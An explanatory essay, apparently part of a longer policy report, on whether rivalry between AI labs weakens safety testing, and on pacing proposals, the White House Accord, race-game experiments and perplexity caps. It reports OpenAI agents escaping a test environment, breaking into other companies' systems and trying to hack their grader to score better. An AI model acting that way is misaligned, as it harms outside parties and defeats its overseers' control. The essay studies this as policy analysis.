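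Short tests can leave a question unanswered. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people supervising them, had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

Testers need access to models as well as time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks, but that some can now read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI also gives some testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards, so they can see abilities that the safeguards might hide.

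Some testers told Axios that their testing time had recently shrunk from weeks to days (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that labs grant access voluntarily, so a tester has "to stay on their good side".

Labs may also have shortened their tests for reasons other than rivalry. They now release models much more often, and many releases are modest updates that hardly need six months of study. OpenAI says it can sometimes improve a model without a major new training run, and that it has built automated tests to keep up. That would explain spending less time testing a small update, but it's a poor reason to rush testing of a much more capable model.

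### What executives and employees say about the pressure

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of two labs said they would rather go more slowly. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes two separate exchanges, which Fudenberg and Koh combine. In one, Demis Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting", and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that. On another panel, Hassabis answered a question about a pause that every competitor joined. Amodei therefore supported a slower pace, which is a weaker position than supporting a pause.

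Such remarks are easy to make. A chief executive who felt trapped in a race would make them, but so would one who wanted to look responsible while developing AI as fast as possible.

The July 2026 employee statement, "Pacing the Frontier", has many more signers. Zvi Mowshowitz counts 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which reproduces the text. The signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", meaning the way AI is speeding up AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

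The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). By one count on the day of publication, using LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Lab employees know the pressure firsthand, but those who signed may not be typical of their colleagues. They also weren't entirely independent of their employers. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result.

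The same summer, OpenAI stopped some of its work on its own. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The only evidence for the pause is Altman's word, and Axios doesn't report how long it lasted. If he was right, competitive pressure doesn't make every unilateral pause impossible. A lab can evidently bear a short one after an alarming accident, when its staff, its customers and the government would all understand the reason. A long pause to prevent an accident that hasn't happened would be harder to sustain.

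### Signs that rivalry helps

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its 2023 safety policy within a few months. Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, but it has the order of events right. Governments also pressed for such policies. Britain asked the labs to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised in Seoul the next year to publish frameworks.

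Voluntary frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU, and those laws have since given labs a separate reason to publish. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second framework to explain how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules. The race to the top therefore seems to have done more to show lawmakers what was practical than to keep the labs' promises strict. A lab can copy a rival's looser rule as easily as a tougher one, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now make allowance for careless competitors.

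The two labs' tests of each other's models in 2025 are a more direct example of rivals improving safety. Each lab briefly gave the other access to models with some safeguards removed, so the other could look for faults that the developer's staff had missed. In one set of tests, OpenAI's researchers found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes. Both labs could learn from this comparison, and neither could have made it as well without a rival whose models were about as good.

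But this was cooperation between competitors, and competition may limit such cooperation. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* summarises an interview in which Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had to work out how to set safety standards despite "the war for talent, users, and the best products". A single lab could also have set up two teams to test each other's work, though they would have had the same employer and probably many of the same blind spots.

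There is very little evidence that buyers choose or pay for safer models. The clearest case came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Claude topped Apple's download charts within days, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Some consumers evidently liked the refusal, but the app was free, and rewarding a lab for turning down a customer isn't the same as paying for a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks a few hours later.

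### Why the labs' record can't settle the question

Measuring how competition affects an AI lab would require knowing how the same lab would act without rivals. Researchers compared English hospitals in areas with many rivals to those in areas with few, but they can't do this with the leading AI labs, which all sell in much the same worldwide market.

The nearest substitute is to compare a lab with its own past. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when no competitor had a model as good, and it has tested later models for far less time, with several rivals close behind. That fits the view that rivalry shortens testing. But over the same years OpenAI also went from a research organisation with few products to a company with hundreds of millions of users and investors to satisfy. A monopoly with the same investors might have hurried too.

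Labs' explanations of their own conduct don solve the problem, because competition is a convenient excuse. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise sounds better blaming careless rivals than saying the promise was costing it money. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that AI companies had held off meaningful regulation for years, so it was "their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". This is too sweeping, since Anthropic paid for campaigns in favour of regulation. But a lab that had fought against binding rules could hardly complain that it lacked protection from careless rivals.

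A lab's excuse would be more believable if it accepted a rule that also bound its rivals, especially one that hurt its own business. Support for the employee statement was only weak evidence that labs would accept such a rule, because the statement was a call for preparations and nobody had to give anything up. The labs' response to the pacing proposals that followed is a better test.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists competitive pressure among the obstacles to managing risk, because it can lead developers to release models sooner and invest less in testing and safeguards. The experts also noted that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that evidence of how well such measures work in practice is still limited. Their conclusion about competition is reasonable, but it rests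 mostly on labs' incentives and not on a measurement of how much care labs would take without competition.

### A race game with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people recruited online played the heads of two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, as the table of points per round shows.

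| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which made nine rounds the average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who were level shared them. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was

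q = p × (number of Unsafe choices ÷ number of rounds),

where p was the maximum risk. It was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but people didn't. People's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The prize probably explains why the maximum risk mattered so little. The next table gives a player's expected points under the rules in a race of exactly nine rounds.

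| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who never makes one, and even in the most dangerous version it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A player considering just one Unsafe choice would therefore see almost no difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. When the maximum risk is 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so players in that group who chose Unsafe were hardly being careless.

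After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied each other. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, players were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe if they were ahead.

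The researchers acknowledge that these patterns came from a search through the data and can't establish cause and effect. They also built a simulation in which players imitate successful strategies. At its standard setting, it predicted that Unsafe play would fall from 98% to about 2% as the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. It matched the real players only when imitation was very weak and random changes of strategy were more common.

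Two features of the game limit what we can learn from it about labs. First, every pair competed under the same rules and nobody developed the technology alone, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful. The real market lacks this comparison too, but the researchers could have included it in their experiment. Second, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and a player who lost the race faced no danger at all. A shared disaster would hurt a careful lab as much as a careless one, and people might have played differently if their rival's recklessness could have hurt them.

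### The same race with AI models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the two-player game to seven AI models, whose choices differed widely. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. People chose it 56% of the time, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

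These figures are a poor basis for ranking the labs, because a model can choose a legal move without understanding the game. When the researchers tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The researchers didn't give this test to the more capable models, which may have understood the game much better.

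The model's choices also depended on how the race was presented. In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the race in different stories. The story changed how often the model chose the safe option when P meant Safe, but had no effect when Q did, although the game was the same.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players. Without instructions about its character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% of the time in the lead, which broadly fits the idea that players take risks because they fear falling behind. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% of the time in the lead. Adding players didn't consistently make the models more or less careful.

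Neither kind of player is much like a company. The people were strangers playing for small sums, with no staff who might resign, no regulator and no reputation to lose. At a lab, engineers, lawyers, executives and investors argue for weeks about whether to release a model. The games are more useful for testing details of an agreement than for predicting what labs will do. For example, they can test whether players copy each other less when they can promise to play Safe and lose points for breaking that promise.

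## Who should set the pace if competition does not

The players in these games couldn't make promises to each other or punish anyone who broke one. AI labs can in principle do both, so they don't have to let competition set the speed of AI development. By late 2026 people had proposed an agreement among the labs, voluntary controls backed by the White House, and binding law. Others still preferred to let competition set the pace.

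| Option | Who decides | Who can check | What stops cheating | What competition loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among labs | Lab executives | Evaluators whom the labs let in | Bad publicity, and rivals who speed up again | Rivalry in speed, and more if the labs start to agree on prices |
| White House Accord | Each lab for itself | Auditors and the lab's own board | Reputation and the fear of stricter rules | Almost nothing |
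| Public law | Lawmakers and regulators | Inspectors with legal powers | Fines, lawsuits and bans | Rivalry in speed, and some newcomers if the rules are expensive |
| Continued competition | Each lab, under pressure from rivals | Customers, rivals and journalists | There is no promise to break | Nothing |

### Amodei's September plan

The best-known plan for slowing down is in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which soon led to the *Buist* lawsuit. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that labs would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

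Amodei gives two reasons for acting in 2026. The first is that AI models had started to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

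When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then couldn't deceive people or act by themselves in any serious way, so looking for those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do show these faults, and Amodei believes that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's case for delay relies on a similar assumption about how much safety researchers would learn. That assumption is more plausible now than in 2023, but during a slowdown researchers still couldn't study faults that appear only in much stronger models.

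Anthropic adopted one part of the plan without waiting for its rivals, promising to let evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR work inside the company. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), they would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. They would examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished product. This would be a large improvement on giving testers a few days before a release. It would also make cheating easier to detect, which is why Fudenberg and Koh suggested something similar.

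The rest of the plan needs other people's consent. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Their governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian countries, as far as they could verify compliance.

Altman replied within a day that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, and that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Hassabis also responded favourably. Altman's reply is the most useful because outsiders can check whether evaluators have arrived at OpenAI. But none of the three said what pace their own company would accept, and it is easy to favour slowing down before anyone has decided by how much.

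*Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published nine days after the essay, called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. It also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, with people remaining part of the process by which AI improves itself. Amodei regards AI's self-improvement as a main reason to slow down. The two positions are compatible only if the labs can agree on how much of the research people must still do or supervise.

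### The November proposals

By November, Amodei wanted a law that would make labs assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic had begun to follow some of these measures voluntarily. Amodei still opposed a complete stop, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

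The essay also defends the race to the top with a story about recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Competition could plausibly spread good habits this way, since labs want engineers at least as much as they want customers. But Amodei is not a neutral source, and he doesn't say which practices spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think the company would like to hear.

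Amodei admits that although a lab can do the most to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, taking the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit isn't worth the acceleration because even Anthropic's standards are far too low for the dangers ahead. If he is right, a lab could have the highest standards in the field and still be unsafe.

OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman praise competition because it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". The passage values competition for these benefits and does not treat it as an end in itself. Altman and Brockman also want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) may become relative to humans. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human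 abilities improved.

Under OpenAI's scheme, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This reverses the burden of proof in Alaga and Schuett's older scheme, *Coordinated pausing*, which lets labs continue until a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The difference matters most when a test is inconclusive, as Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge were, because the lab could continue under the older scheme but would have to wait under OpenAI's.

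Altman and Brockman want the limits to apply to every lab so that careful ones don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without those details, a lab can't know what it would be agreeing to.

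### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on ability requires a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. This is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and the passage has n tokens, then

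perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it gave each one a probability of one in six, its perplexity would be 6, so better models score lower. Under a limit, labs could not go below a certain score until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate the measure with little compute, and it doesn't max out as an exam does once models answer every question correctly. OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". But labs would have to use the same secret passages and score them per character rather than per token, because some divide text into tokens differently.

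A bigger problem is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Labs could get round a limit on it by doing more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. Suppose two models predict text equally well, but one has also had months of practice at breaking into computers. They would have the same perplexity, even though only one was a skilled hacker. A lab at the limit could keep making its models more dangerous this way, and its rivals would have to do the same to keep up, so the labs would still be racing in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

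No single score is likely to avoid this problem, because labs will always have a reason to improve whatever the score leaves out. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures. Altman and Brockman also say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That relates much more directly to the danger than a model's skill at predicting text, although it is harder to express as a number.

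### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The American government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, a company that trains frontier models should have four layers of control:

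1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other computer systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
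4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open turning these measures into law, but it creates no legal duties now. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also spoke in favour of working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

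*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description seems more accurate, because a lab that follows every line of the accord may still develop its models as fast as it likes. Gan expects the incentive to race to remain as strong as before.

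Enforcement is also missing. The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, whose members may be independent of its managers but still answer to its owners. No public official has the power to act on a bad report. If each company chooses its own auditor, the auditors may become lenient, as New York's garages did.

The accord could still do some good. An internal team that looks for faults will probably find some, and a director who has received a written warning can't later claim ignorance in court. If the labs or Congress eventually set a speed limit, they will need auditors who already understand how each company works. The accord also preserves almost all the benefits of competition for the public, since the companies can still compete on price, quality and speed.

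### Why critics don't want the labs to govern themselves

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and believes Amodei is sincere. But Karpf objects to companies designing the rules that bind them. When Amodei wrote the September essay, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, for example by making other labs adopt practices it already had, and that the company could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

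Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the government requires those supervisors, and a bank that ignores them risks large fines. Karpf thinks evaluators without such power would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at about $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking, and paying them as much would probably take money from people invested in that company's success.

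The argument about power is stronger than the argument about pay. Bank supervisors also earn much less than many of the people they supervise, and some of them later go to work for banks. A law wouldn't end that, but it would stop a lab from sending its evaluators home after an embarrassing report. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. The right to publish gives evaluators some protection, because the public would notice if a company expelled them just after they criticised it, but this is much weaker than a legal right to stay.

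Amodei had called on governments to require the same access at other labs, so he wasn't asking the public to rely on promises alone. Karpf would still prefer that public agencies use the powers they have. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That would help with fraud and defective products, but it seems a poor way to set the speed of AI development, because a lawsuit usually begins after the harm.

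Hanley and Rao share Karpf's distrust of the companies, but accept that labs may have to hold safety talks with each other before the government is ready to lead. Their article proposes a structure for such talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". On this view, an agreement among labs is at best a temporary substitute for public rules, and the labs shouldn't get an antitrust exemption for making one.

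Some critics think governments should do more than set a pace. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants them to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable however slowly it arrived, setting a pace would only postpone the disaster.

### How a common rule could leave labs competing

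In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI compared cooperation between labs to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. The comparison supports public law at least as well as it supports a private agreement. American airlines have been free to set their own fares and routes since 1978, but a government agency still certifies aircraft and licenses pilots. Airlines can undercut each other on ticket prices, but not by flying planes the agency has grounded.

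An AI law could work similarly. No lab could train or release a model above a certain level of ability until a regulator had accepted its evidence of safety. Below that level, labs would compete on price, reliability and service as they do now. Labs would have a reason to find cheaper ways of meeting the safety standard, so some of the discovery that Hayek valued would be about safety.

The labs' incentives depend heavily on how the regulator lifts the limit. If it admits all the labs together, none gains an advantage from being first, as under the common rule in Gan's model. But a lab then gains little by solving a safety problem early, because it has to wait for the others. If the regulator admits each lab as soon as it qualifies, labs will compete to produce evidence of safety, as Anthropic hoped they would in 2023. They will also be tempted to exaggerate that evidence, and the regulator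 will need enough expertise to notice. A compromise would be to admit labs one at a time but make the first wait a few months, which would reduce the advantage of being first without removing it.

Audits are a milder form of regulation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers be required to publish regular reports on the risks they pose and to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The proposal would be stronger if the government assigned the evaluator.

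Liability leaves the most room for competition, since each lab decides how to avoid harm and pays if it fails. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that labs should pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage, agrees with him that liability isn't enough on its own. It does little to prevent a disaster that costs more than the lab is worth, so it has to work alongside a limit or an audit.

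A federal law could also weaken safety if it preempted, or cancelled, state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but it will take years to develop ways to measure the loss of control over AI and to train people to carry out the tests. In the meantime, both the states and the federal government might lack effective rules.

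OpenAI has accepted in principle that lawmakers should make the important decisions. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that these decisions belong to "democratic processes", and points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons that no company can match. But Kitson reported in September that the elections and the defence budget left Congress little chance of passing an AI law before the end of the year, and that Trump had dismissed warnings about threats to human existence as fabrications.

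### The case for letting competition continue

People who oppose a slowdown argue that it would delay AI's benefits, protect the leading labs from newcomers and hand the lead to China. Amodei himself cites his father's death, from a disease that became curable only a few years later, as an example of the harm delay can do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI will one day save a million lives a year, and that pacing delays this by a year, so that a million people die whom AI would have saved. Pacing would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the probability of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people by more than one in 8,000. People who accept Gan's main estimates will find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but those who think that such a disaster is practically impossible, or that researchers would learn nothing in the extra year, should oppose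 the delay.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading labs depends on what it limits. If a law caps ability, the leaders must stop at the cap while the others catch up, so they lose their advantage and buyers get more choice among models of similar quality. If it limits how much each lab may improve in a year, the leaders stay ahead for as long as the limit lasts. Altman and Brockman propose caps on ability, whereas Amodei writes in his September essay of limits on the rate of progress, which could favour Anthropic if every lab had to obey the same rate.

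Amodei has also argued that rules should place fewer burdens on small companies that aren't at the frontier, as Lawfare notes. This would spare most start-ups, but it would do less for a company about to become a frontier lab, which would face the full cost of the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. A regulator could reduce this problem by funding the tests with a levy on the largest labs.

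The objection about China is harder to answer. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs don't, an authoritarian government may get the most powerful models first, and the world may be no safer. This is partly why Amodei opposes a complete stop.

A simple calculation shows how much time the United States could gain. Suppose Chinese labs trail by L months, American labs slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, and Chinese labs continue at a fraction c of that speed. If c is greater than s, the American lead disappears after L/(c − s) months, and by then the slowdown has delayed the frontier by

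L(1 − s)/(c − s) months.

According to Epoch AI, the average gap since 2023 has been seven months. If Chinese labs continue at full speed, the delay is seven months, whatever speed the Americans choose. That is less than the year or two Amodei wants. But if American labs go at half speed and Chinese labs slow to three quarters, the delay is 14 months. The argument therefore depends on whether a slowdown in America would also slow China down.

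AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on the export of advanced chips, which would slow Chinese labs more directly. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose and thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

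The Chinese government may also care less about having the best model than Americans assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that China's strategy is to accept models a year or two behind and put them to work faster, in robots, drones and weapons. If this is right, China wouldn't necessarily race harder because America had slowed down, and a limit on new models would do little to stop American companies from using the ones they had. But a government that is content to be second might change its mind if it had a chance to take the lead, so the argument is weaker for a long slowdown than for a short one.

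An agreement with China would deal with the problem most directly. The two countries took a small step in September by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress recommends that they use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* goes further and proposes an international body, working with the United Nations, that could restrict the most dangerous systems. If China joined, this body could apply a common rule to nearly every frontier lab, but it would take the longest to set up, and inspectors would have to verify work that both governments treat as a military secret.

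### How each view of competition ranks the options

Someone who values competition for its own sake would rank continued competition first and the White House Accord close behind, because the accord barely restricts rivalry. They would see a legal limit as a real loss but could accept a narrow, temporary one against a serious danger. They would normally rank an agreement among the labs last, because the rivals themselves would decide how much rivalry to allow.

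A judge who thinks courts must protect competition without asking whether it does good would rank the options by who had chosen them. Continued competition and a new law would be equally acceptable, because both would follow from a decision by elected lawmakers. The accord would be acceptable while each company applied its controls separately, though the regular meetings could raise legal problems if the companies began to discuss release dates. An agreement to slow down would first need permission from Congress.

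People who want competition mainly for better products and a check on powerful labs would probably choose a law that required independent audits and kept labs liable for harm. Buyers would then know more about what they were getting, and labs would have more reason to compete on safety. The accord would be a weaker version of the same thing. These people would be wary of a speed limit, but warier of a private agreement, because executives who meet to discuss how fast to improve their models could easily start discussing prices.

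Those who think competition fails where labs share the risk of disaster would reverse much of this order. They would rank a binding limit on every lab first, then an agreement that outsiders could verify, then the accord, and continued competition last. Their choice between a law and an agreement may depend on timing. A law would better prevent cheating and give the public a say, but if Amodei is right that the danger could become severe within six to 12 months, an imperfect agreement that labs could make in weeks might do more good than a good law that took Congress three years.
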